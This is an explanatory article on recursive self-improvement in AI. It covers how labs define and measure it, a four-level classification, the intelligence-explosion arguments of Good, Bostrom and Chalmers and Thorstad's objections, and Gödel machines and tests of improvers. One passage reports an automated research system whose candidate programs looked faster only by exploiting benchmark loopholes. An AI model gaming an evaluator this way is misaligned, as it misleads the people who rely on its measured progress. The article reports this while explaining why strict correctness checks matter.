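# Recursive self-improvement in AI: what the term means, its four levels, and why forecasts about it are hard to test

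## How AI systems are built, and where AI can take over the work

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the idea that AI can help build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, and so on. It dates from the 1960s and for decades mostly interested theorists. AI companies now report progress towards it but disagree on what it is. Some count any feedback from AI that goes into improving a model, while others count only AI that makes the improvements fully autonomously (Associated Press, *What is recursive self-improvement?*, Fortune, September 2026).

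AI companies describe recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that it sees "early signs" of RSI in today's systems, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *RSI Is the New AGI*. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, by the Japanese research company Sakana AI, puts the turning point at the stage where AI agents write, benchmark and verify the code of their own underlying architectures. Anthropic and OpenAI were both selling agents that write software by then, so their assessments probably differ more because of how they define RSI than because of what their systems can do.

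### The development loop

A model is the part of an AI system that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The output depends on numbers inside the model called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A program sets the weights through a process called training. It gives the model one example after another, measures how far each output is from the right one (engineers call this error the loss), and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

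The people who build AI spend most of their effort writing the training program, gathering data, choosing the model's architecture (its internal layout), and keeping large numbers of chips running. Anthropic divides this work into engineering (code, infrastructure and overseeing training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next).

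Much of that work follows a loop. Someone chooses a goal, proposes a change, implements it, runs the experiment, judges the result and decides what to keep. The next round starts from the improved version.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is an example of the loop small enough to follow. Entrants train a small language model to a fixed loss in as little time as possible. According to Turing Post's *What is Recursive Self-Improvement?*, people cut the time from about 45 minutes to 79.7 seconds over two years, and in 2026 an automated research system from the company Recursive cut it to 77.5 seconds.

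For example, the goal of one round might be to reach the same loss in less training time. Someone proposes doing part of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which a chip can process faster than longer numbers but which are less precise. Implementing this means rewriting some of the training code, and running the experiment means training the model from scratch and timing it. Judging the result can go wrong in at least two ways. The lower precision may prevent the model from ever reaching the target loss, or the run may have been fast by luck, since times vary a little between runs. If the change passes both checks, it stays in the code, and the next proposal has to beat the new time.

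Recursive's system combined this kind of 8-bit arithmetic with several other small changes, which together saved 2.2 seconds, just under 3%. Most proposals save nothing. The blog post *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an automated run of roughly 700 attempts, of which 20 survived. Those 20 changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by 11%, and the gains held on a model twice as deep. With about one success in 35 attempts, a loop like this is practical only if evaluating each attempt takes little time and compute and the evaluation is hard to game.

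Researchers call whatever does the judging an evaluator. It can be a set of tests, a person, a proof checker or another model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, includes the evaluator in its definition of self-improvement, so a new version is "better" only by some evaluator's measure. That measure can be wrong. When Recursive's system tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips, some candidates appeared faster only because they exploited loopholes in the benchmark. Without strict correctness checks, the loop would have kept them and counted them as progress.

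A model by itself only produces output. To edit a file or time a training run, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. A model that uses a harness to act, look at the result and act again until it finishes the job is called an agent. Chen and colleagues point out that the same model is not an agent when it is called once for a single answer. They also note that an agent can inspect and edit its own harness, which makes harness changes the most concrete form of an AI "rewriting itself".

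The model that improves is usually a different one from the model that did the work. Claude, for example, helps build the next Claude, whose weights come from a new round of training. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore treats the "self" in the term as purely structural, with no philosophical implications, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows the process to involve a system of agents, people, automated evaluators and computers. Some people do mean a single machine that modifies itself. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* uses "hard RSI" only for an AI that makes a more efficient version of itself with the same memories and goals, and "easy RSI" for AI researchers replacing human ones.

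### Which steps AI already does

People can hand over each step of the loop to AI separately, and AI companies handed over the middle steps much sooner than some others. Anthropic tests every new Claude model by asking it to make a program that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speedup of real training, since it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code has. The results are more useful for comparing models with each other and with a person. The test also covers only implementing and running, because people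 had already chosen the goal and written the checks.

Anthropic's everyday work looks similar. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Claude has also taken over part of the judging. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes, and when Anthropic ran it on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People still review code too, and their reviews have become a bottleneck. Claude has taken over the least in choosing goals, where Anthropic reports that large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in both engineering and research.

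Writing code is also a smaller part of the job than the 80% figure suggests. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from the forecasting group Epoch AI, lists more than sixty tasks involved in making a frontier model. The tasks fall into six categories, which the site Envisioning gives as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate. "Run" includes watching training runs for trouble, keeping clusters of chips working and keeping the finished product stable for users.

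In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its model research and development, Fortune reported. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Within a few months, Anthropic could accurately put AI's share of its work at 80% by counting lines of code or at 26% by counting tasks that Claude leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track three things: the share of AI research done by AI, the oversight of agents, and the allocation of computing power.

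### A ladder with four levels

The table below sorts the uses of AI in AI development by how much people are still involved. This is a working classification, since the field has no standard one. *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) has five levels with different boundaries, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six, and *ZGCM-1* (2026) grades each stage of development separately.

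| Level | What AI does | What people still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Makes training data or feedback | Set the objective, the training method and the tests | STaR, in which a model trains on its own worked solutions |
| Two | Searches for better designs within limits that people set | Define what may change and how to score it; decide whether to use the result | AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms |
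| Three | Writes code and runs research as an agent, under human direction | Choose the projects, review the work, approve what goes into the next model | Claude agents at Anthropic |
| Four | Builds its successor without people | Nothing inside the loop, though they may own the chips and watch from outside | No public example |

The first two examples appear in the survey by Chen and colleagues. The division of labour at level one follows the blog post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes the model's output as feeding a loop that stays fixed.

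A lab can operate at several levels at once. In the same week, it can train on data that a model wrote, use a search program to tune its chip code, and have agents run experiments.

The line between levels three and four is the hardest to draw. Chen and colleagues separate cases by who validates an improvement. A person may review every change, may audit the outcomes and control deployment while an automatic signal steers the work, or may be absent. Nearly all the papers they surveyed belong to the middle case. If agents do everything except release the finished model, which a person does by pressing a button, the lab is at level three on the ladder, but only just, and someone else could reasonably put it at four. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly allows an autonomous process to depend on human infrastructure, but says that anyone who claims to have one should specify how much human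 involvement remains and where.

The levels also don't measure how fast AI improves. A lab can move from level one to level three and produce better models at the same rate as before if people still do the slow steps.

### One imaginary lab

People use "recursive self-improvement" in at least four senses. The oldest comes from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument and describes a runaway process in which machines design better machines until they far surpass human intelligence. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) adopts a stricter technical sense, which requires a system to improve the mechanisms that produce its further gains as well as its skill at ordinary tasks. The broadest sense covers any use of AI in making the next AI. Anthropic uses the term for an AI that builds its successor without people.

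In a hypothetical lab, AI agents write 90% of the code and run experiments overnight. People choose the projects, read the results and decide which changes go into the next model. Has this lab achieved recursive self-improvement?

In the broadest sense, recursive self-improvement has clearly already begun, and it began long before AI agents worked well. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. But this definition is so broad that practically every AI company meets it.

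If the term means improving the improver, whether the imaginary lab qualifies depends on what its agents work on at night, which the description leaves out. Work on the company's phone app would not feed back into the loop. But the agents might speed up the training code and rewrite the research tools, so that next year's agents do better research. That would meet Turing Post's definition, which requires that AI improve the systems that develop future AI and that those improvements strengthen the next research cycle. It would not meet the definition in *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents*, which requires a system to rewrite its own improvement mechanism and to validate and apply the changes itself, because people in the lab decide what to keep. Two careful readers who both took the strict view could therefore disagree about the lab even if they knew what the agents worked on.

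If recursive self-improvement means an AI building its successor without people, the imaginary lab has not achieved it. That would be true even if agents wrote every line of code, because people still pick the projects. Anthropic resembles the imaginary lab fairly closely, and it says it has not reached recursive self-improvement in this sense. Jack Clark, who wrote the company's essay with Marina Favaro, has since made room for a weaker claim. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes him distinguishing a "maximalist" version, the autonomous successor, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speedup in the productivity of the AI labs. The imaginary lab might qualify for the prosaic version if its speedup compounds.

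Nobody could tell from this description whether the lab is in an intelligence explosion, because the description covers who does the work but not how fast the models are improving. Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, told the Associated Press that progress speeds up as AI does more of the work, since AI operates much faster than people. That may be so, but in this lab the results still go unread each morning until a person gets to them. To tell whether an explosion is under way, an observer would need records from several successive models showing whether each one made the next gain larger or quicker to arrive than the last.

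## Recursive self-improvement as the cause of an intelligence explosion: Good and Bostrom

I. J. Good gave the original argument for expecting an intelligence explosion in three sentences of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper mostly about how brains and machines might store meaning. His argument doesn't use data from real machines.

### Good's argument

Split into steps, the argument runs:

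1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

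Good's argument applies only to machines that meet his definition of ultraintelligence, so it would not apply to a system that outdid every mathematician but designed computers badly. The third step also needs a reason, which Good left out. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers reasons that because people designed the first such machine, a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself.

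The main gap in the argument is between steps three and four. Step three covers only what one machine could do once. An explosion requires that the machine does it, that the next machine does it too, and that the gains stay large and arrive quickly. Good asserted that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but gave no reasons to expect these conditions to hold.

Good used the word "explosion" in different senses between 1959 and 1965. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described an explosion in which people hand all the problems of science and technology to machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the explosion is in science, and a note explains that "explosive" means developing far faster than any science has before. An observer could check that, at least roughly, by comparing rates of discovery. In 1965, Good applied the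 word to intelligence and gave no rate.

In Good's account, people build the first ultraintelligent machine and ultraintelligent machines design all the later ones. This produces a line of successors and does not require any one program to rewrite itself. Good did not use the phrase "recursive self-improvement", which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised decades later. He brought in self-improvement only to answer a problem from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. In both papers he had in mind a machine that gets bigger, and he never mentioned one that edits its own code.

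Good was also less certain than "unquestionably" suggests. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought this unlikely, and he guessed that the whole development would arrive in 1978. An editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. Critics still raise more or less the same objection.

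### Bostrom's equation

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, describes a "seed AI", a system that can improve its own architecture. At first it might rely on trial and error and on help from its programmers. Later it would understand its own workings well enough to design new algorithms for itself, and each improved version might design a better one. Bostrom calls this recursive self-improvement and says it could lead to an intelligence explosion under some conditions. His seed AI is closer to a single self-modifying system than anything Good described.

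In Chapter 4, Bostrom considers how long it would take to get from roughly human-level intelligence to superintelligence, a transition he calls the takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. People would have time to respond to a slow takeoff with new laws or institutions, but almost no time to respond to a fast one.

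The speed depends on two quantities:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a team doubles its effort, intelligence rises twice as fast if recalcitrance stays the same, but no faster than before if recalcitrance also doubles.

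The effort can come from the people building the system, from the rest of the world, or from the system itself. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point where the system begins to supply most of the effort. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next one. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom expects optimization power to rise during the takeoff and thinks recalcitrance will probably fall. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one.

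### One equation, three futures

Suppose a system's intelligence, I, starts at 1, and the system supplies all its own optimization power, equal to 0.5I per year. How I grows then depends only on recalcitrance.

If recalcitrance stays at 1, intelligence grows at a rate of 0.5 × I. This is exponential growth, like compound interest, and intelligence doubles every 1.39 years.

If recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that it always equals 1/I, the rate becomes 0.5 × I². Intelligence is 2 after one year, 4 after a year and a half, and 8 after a year and three quarters. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the formula (I = 1/(1 − 0.5t), with t in years) reaches infinity at year 2. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth.

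If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, and intelligence grows by 0.5 every year.

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence at year 1 | At year 1.9 | At year 10 | Years to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 2 | 20 | Already infinite | 1.998 |
| Constant at 1 | 1.65 | 2.59 | 148 | 13.8 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 1.5 | 1.95 | 6 | 1,998 |

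The system in each row improves itself, starts from the same point, and puts the same share of its intelligence into the work. In one row it becomes a thousand times more intelligent in two years, while in another that takes about as long as the time since the Roman Empire. Recursive self-improvement alone therefore doesn't determine how fast a system's intelligence grows.

Whether intelligence becomes infinite is a poor guide to what would matter in practice, though. Intelligence becomes infinite at year 20 if recalcitrance falls slightly, as I to the power −0.1, but never does if recalcitrance rises slightly, as I to the power 0.1. Yet the first system's intelligence passes 1,000 just before year 10 and the second's just before year 20, and people living through either would probably call it an explosion.

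Bostrom illustrates the 1/I assumption with a case in which people apply a constant effort, enough by itself to double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system initially contributes an equal amount. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, reports that intelligence in this model doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, and becomes infinite at month 18.

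Nobody had measured how the recalcitrance of AI changes as AI becomes more intelligent, and Bostrom did not claim to have. He asked readers to suppose that capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort, which he took to be about the historical pace of hardware and software combined. If effort stays constant while each year's gain is bigger than the last, each unit of gain must take less effort than the one before, and recalcitrance works out to exactly 1/I. So the assumption that produces the explosion is based on a loose reading of one historical trend.

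Bostrom also gave reasons why recalcitrance might be low around the human level. For instance, a system might lack only one insight, or it might improve quickly by reading a large library or moving to more hardware. These gains are possible, but it isn't clear that they would continue. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* pointed out that spare hardware and unread content provide only one-off gains, and that AI projects had probably used up both already.

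### Chalmers's version

Four years before Bostrom's book, Chalmers restated Good's argument as a series of premises, so that a critic would have to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the most intelligent human by as much as that human exceeds a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a war or a decision not to build them.

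The last premise describes Good's explosion and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer. If the thesis holds, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the system that started the series. Chalmers also describes how the thesis could fail, with a 10% gain leading to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. An endless series of those gains compounds to only about 21%. The two series differ in their loop gain, the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces, which is 1 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

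Chalmers admits that the thesis may not hold forever. His argument only requires it to hold for some class of systems that people can build, over enough generations to reach superintelligence. This makes his argument considerably harder to refute than Good's, because showing that there is a distant limit would not refute it.

His evidence for the thesis is thin. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability separated Alan Turing, who could design a computer, from an average human, who would design nothing of importance. Thorstad has two good objections. The example comes from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it cannot show that large returns continue over many generations. It also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design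 a computer.

Chalmers's argument can meet the second objection because it works without the word "intelligence" if some other capacity amplifies itself. He suggests programming ability, since better programmers might create systems that program better still. Thorstad anticipates this answer and replies that Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all, so the example still doesn't support the thesis. He is right about Turing's machines, but today's AI agents have some ability to design and program. Researchers can now look for evidence in successive models instead of arguing from Turing's machines, though the first objection stands until they find it.

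Chalmers's argument also doesn't establish how fast the improvement would be. By "soon after" he means within decades, so his conclusion could come true during what Bostrom calls a slow takeoff. Even that timing depends on a separate assumption that the later systems run on much faster hardware than the human brain. He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation, since people may choose not to build AI+, or AI+ systems may choose not to build successors.

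### Thorstad's objections

Unlike many critics, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level. He disputes the predicted growth in intelligence, and puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects that growth to keep accelerating through a thousandfold increase or more.

Part of his case is that fast growth usually ends. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. The United Nations instead projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Past acceleration is therefore weak evidence that growth will keep accelerating. The best reply is that an intelligence explosion does not have to last long. Chalmers's argument requires only a limited number of generations, and intelligence could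 level off and still end up far above the human level. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain why it would level off so late.

Thorstad's most important objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Research productivity also fell in the chip industry, by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, as Moore's law describes, only because the industry kept adding labour and money. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking for them.

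The reply to Thorstad's objection is that research effort grows too. A drug company has to hire more scientists to make up for harder problems, whereas in Bostrom's loop each improvement automatically adds to the research effort. Growth accelerates if effort rises faster than difficulty. Thorstad notes that some models predict explosive growth even though they include declining research productivity. His objection therefore does not rule out an explosion, but it does make the 1/I assumption look like an odd default. Under that assumption, each unit of intelligence gained makes the next easier to gain, and anyone who adopts it should have strong evidence.

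Bottlenecks can also slow the loop, even when ideas are plentiful. Thorstad borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time can shrink to almost nothing and the remaining tenth cannot shrink at all, the algorithm runs at most ten times faster. AI development has parts that resist speeding up, such as mining materials and building chip factories. A defender of the intelligence explosion can answer that a tenfold speedup is still large, and that a more capable system would work on whatever was slowest. Thorstad concludes in that passage that bottlenecks would slow self-improvement, which is easier to defend than his later summary that a single bottleneck would halt an explosion. Slowing self-improvement may still be enough to turn a fast takeoff into a moderate or slow one.

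Physical limits work in a similar way. Thorstad points out that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more of them into the same area makes heat harder to control. Chalmers accepts that physics sets a limit but sees little reason to think that human intelligence is anywhere near it, since it would be surprising if evolution had happened to reach the maximum. He is probably right, but his argument is only about how high the limit is. Thorstad also asks how long it would take to find the new materials and build the new factories needed to approach it.

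Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues covering chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. Some of this difference may come from the scales used to measure performance, though not in weather forecasting. In chess, for example, a gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in odds.

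Thorstad also challenged defenders to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Anthropic's test of how much Claude can speed up a training program is a candidate, though it measures only one narrow skill.

### The unit, the boundary and the crossover

Thorstad and Bostrom both appeal to Moore's law but draw opposite conclusions from it. Thorstad says that recalcitrance was rising, because each doubling came to need eighteen times as much research effort. But Bostrom's equation counts effort per unit of intelligence, and a doubling is not a fixed unit. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew roughly three-million-fold. If each transistor counts as one unit, the effort per extra unit fell by a factor of more than 100,000, and recalcitrance was falling almost as fast as 1/I. On the same data, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold if each doubling counts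 as one unit.

Counting transistors is too generous. As Thorstad observes, it would make the computers of 2022 about 33 million times as intelligent as those of 1972. But the equation needs some unit, and Bostrom never defined one. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the biggest problem with the book's argument is its neglect of what intelligence is. Chalmers saw the same difficulty in his own version. If the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts the argument to scales that fit people's intuitions, which probably rules out the transistor count but leaves many other scales.

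A better unit might be the amount of research a system can do, measured, for instance, by the number of skilled researchers whose work it could do. The numerator of Bostrom's equation would then have a definite meaning, and people could try to measure recalcitrance by how much progress a given amount of research produces. This comes close to the version of Chalmers's argument that doesn't rely on the concept of intelligence. Chalmers acknowledges that an explosion in the ability to build AI would matter to everyone else only if other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, increased with it.

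Bostrom's framework also leaves open what counts as "the system", and the date of crossover depends on the answer. If it is a single model, then the people, chips and other models around it all supply effort from outside. If it is a whole AI company, the staff are part of the system, and the company has supplied most of its own optimization power since it was founded. If it is all of human civilisation, nothing is outside the system, and crossover happened before there were computers. Good met the same problem in 1962, when he imagined machines that communicate so closely that whether they are one machine or several becomes "a matter of definition", though little depended on the answer for him.

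Even if only the AI counts as the system, crossover would be hard to detect. At Anthropic, Claude writes well over half the lines of code but leads well under half of the research and development. Bostrom's definition weights effort by quality, which neither measure does, and one good decision about what to try next may contribute more to progress than a million lines of code. The most direct test would be to remove the AI and see how much progress slowed, but a company racing its competitors is unlikely to do that for long.

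## The strict meaning: getting better at getting better

Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as self-improvement that makes a system better at improving itself, not only at ordinary tasks. The improver, the part of the system that produces improvements, must itself get better. Unlike Bostrom's equation, this definition does not depend on how fast intelligence grows or who supplies the effort.

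Suppose a chess program plays against itself every night and trains on the games, and after a year it beats every human player. If it trained the same way all year, it got better at chess without any recursion. If it also found a better way to choose which games to study, so that it learned more from each night's play, it improved its method of improving. You could not tell from its chess rating alone which of these had happened.

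### Seed AI

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) traces this definition to works that Yudkowsky published in 2001 and 2007, the later being the book chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". His subject was "seed AI", a term Bostrom later took up. Zhang and colleagues credit Yudkowsky with settling the definition, but someone else may have used the phrase earlier. The idea is older. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann suggested that machines below a certain complexity could build only simpler machines, while those above it could build ones more complex than themselves.

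Yudkowsky also named the opposite case, "non-recursive optimization". Yampolskiy (2015) reports in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the term describes one component optimizing another. Ordinary model training fits this description, because the training program repeatedly adjusts the weights but does not change itself.

### The Gödel machine

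The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the strict meaning its most exact form in *Goedel Machines*, which dates from 2003. The machine is a theoretical design, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referring formulas inspired it. It works in four steps:

1. The machine starts with a program that has two parts. A problem solver, which may be quite poor, deals with the outside world. A proof searcher runs alongside it. The machine also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings, and its goal, such as earning as much reward as possible over its remaining lifetime.
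2. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites of the program, and for each one it looks for a proof that the rewrite is worth making.
3. The proof has to establish one particular statement, the target theorem: making this rewrite now leads to higher expected reward than leaving the program as it is.
4. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite. The rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher, and whatever searcher the machine then has looks for the next one.

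The machine can replace its proof searcher, so it can improve the part of itself that finds improvements. If the proof searcher were fixed and upgraded only the problem solver, the optimization would not be recursive.

The target theorem must show that making a rewrite now is better than leaving the current program running, which includes continuing to search for other rewrites. Suppose a Gödel machine earns one point for every problem it solves, solves 10 an hour, and has 1,000 hours left. A rewrite that takes 20 hours to install and raises the rate to 11 an hour would earn 980 × 11 = 10,780 points, against 10,000 if nothing ever changed. That comparison doesn't prove the theorem, because the current program might soon find something better if it kept searching. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007), Schmidhuber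 calls a rewrite that meets this requirement globally optimal, because the machine has already proved that waiting for an alternative is not worthwhile.

A rewrite might speed up only the proof searcher, which solves no problems itself. The machine then has to prove that faster searching will lead to later rewrites whose benefits outweigh the time this one takes. The theorem covers such cases because it concerns reward over the machine's whole remaining life, which includes the effects of every later rewrite. According to Zhang and colleagues, this means the same kind of proof applies at every level, so the design needs no separate improver of the improver, and no improver above that.

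Nobody has built a full version. According to an account of the machine at Serious Science, the design allows for uncertainty about the real world because the theorem is about expected reward, and researchers already prove theorems about expected rewards in worlds that involve chance. The amount of computation the search needs is a much bigger obstacle than uncertainty. Yampolskiy describes the approach as optimal in theory and computationally infeasible in practice. The machine also has to pass over any improvement whose value it cannot prove. Unlimited computing power would not remove this limit, because Gödel's own incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms.

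For today's AI, writing the axioms is also a problem. Nobody knows how to state facts about a large language model that would prove a new set of instructions will make it a better programmer, so people find out by trying the instructions. Schmidhuber argued in 2007 that if the machine has no provably useful way to rewrite itself, humans won't find one either, but that holds only if the humans also have to prove it. The systems that borrowed the machine's name, and others like them, used tests instead of proofs.

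### Yampolskiy's three levels

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted software that changes itself into three levels. Self-modification changes the code without improving it, as when a computer virus disguises itself to evade detection. Self-improvement, which he also calls weak self-improvement, tunes a program to its task but is unlikely to change the basic method. He includes genetic algorithms, which breed variants of a solution and keep the best, in this level and expects their gains to shrink once they have found the easy improvements. Recursive, or strong, self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better" and can replace its whole approach more than once. In 2015 he knew of no working example of such a system.

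His standard excludes some things that others would count, such as a system buying more memory of the kind it already has. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify.

Yampolskiy also gives an example of self-improvement that runs out, in which a program that rewrites other programs to run faster is applied to its own code. It might become 20% more efficient the first time and 3% the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. It stops because it makes code faster without changing what the code does, so the new version finds the same improvements as the old one, only sooner.

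The weak point in his definition is that it includes a forecast. He writes that a true recursive self-improver would, in theory, escape diminishing returns and make larger improvements over time. But a system could get better at improving itself for five rounds and then stop, and it would be odd to decide afterwards that those rounds were not recursive. It seems better to ask whether the system got better at improving itself, and separately how long this lasted.

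Yampolskiy reserved the word "recursive" for his top level, but Zhang and colleagues later called his middle level "weak RSI". They place virtually all current language models and agents in the middle level and say that no deployed system has convincingly reached the top. A current model can therefore count as recursively self-improving under their label but not under his.

### How to test an improver

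A rising score does not show that a system has become better at improving itself. Suppose a robot succeeds in 50% of its attempts to grasp an object, and one round of training raises this to 60%. The robot then revises its training procedure, and the next round raises its success rate to 75%. The second gain is larger, but the old procedure might have produced it too, since a robot that grasps more often also collects more useful experience. To find out, researchers can train one copy of the 60% robot with the old procedure and another with the new one, then compare the results.

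Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, turn this comparison into a formal test. They call the thing that gets trained the learner. For each improver, they define:

gain = learner's score after a fixed budget of improvement − learner's score at the start

The revised improver has to produce a larger average gain than the old one over repeated runs. If the old procedure takes the robot from 60% to 70% and the new one takes it from 60% to 75%, the new one's gain is 5 percentage points larger. The comparison is fair only if both improvers start from the same learner, have the same resources, and face independent tests that neither could use while training. The robot study would also have to count staff time, energy and how often someone resets the scene, because a procedure can look efficient if it uses more of the resources that nobody counts.

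A positive difference isn't enough. If the old procedure brings the robot down to 40% and the new one brings it down to 45%, the new one is better by the same 5 points but still makes the robot worse. Han and colleagues therefore require the revised improver to produce an absolute gain as well as a relative one. They also want records showing that the system made the revision itself, because an engineer could pass the rest of the test by writing a better training procedure, which would be ordinary engineering.

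They propose running the comparison in two ways. In the first, both improvers get the same data, to show which uses it better. In the second, each collects its own data within the same limits, so an improver that has learned to run more informative experiments gets credit for it. Using only the first comparison could miss a real advance, since choosing the right experiment is a large part of research.

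This test defines L3, the top of their four-level scale. At L0, a system adapts during a task but loses those changes afterward. At L1, it keeps what it has learned. At L2, it revises part of its improvement process and uses the revised version later. At L3, there is also evidence that the revised version works better. Because the levels depend on evidence, a system whose revised process does work better could still be rated L2 if nobody has run the comparison.

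*Vision in the Era of Agents* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses similar labels for agents that work with images and video, but defines the top level differently. Its L2 covers agents that keep improvements made by a fixed updater, while its L3 requires the agent to revise the updater and then use the revised version. The paper puts several methods presented as RSI at L2. VideoHarness-RSI, for example, searches for better programs to select and arrange video evidence for an unchanging model. The programs get better, but the component that proposes them and the rule for accepting them stay the same. The section on L3 includes GUI0, which trains agents to operate software. GUI0 trains a second agent to choose practice tasks near the limit of what the first can do, then uses the second agent to set the next round of tasks.

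"L3" means different things on the two scales. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a third scale, which has six levels and separates gains on one task from gains across several.

| What a study shows | Han and colleagues | Chen, Ge and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system adapts during a task, then forgets | L0 | L1 | L0 |
| It keeps improvements made by a fixed improver | L1 | L2 | L1 on one task, L3 across tasks |
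| It revises its improver and uses the revised version | L2 | L3 | L2 on one task, L4 across tasks |
| The revised improver produces larger gains in a fair comparison | L3 | L3, with no separate level | L5, if this holds across tasks and over successive rounds |

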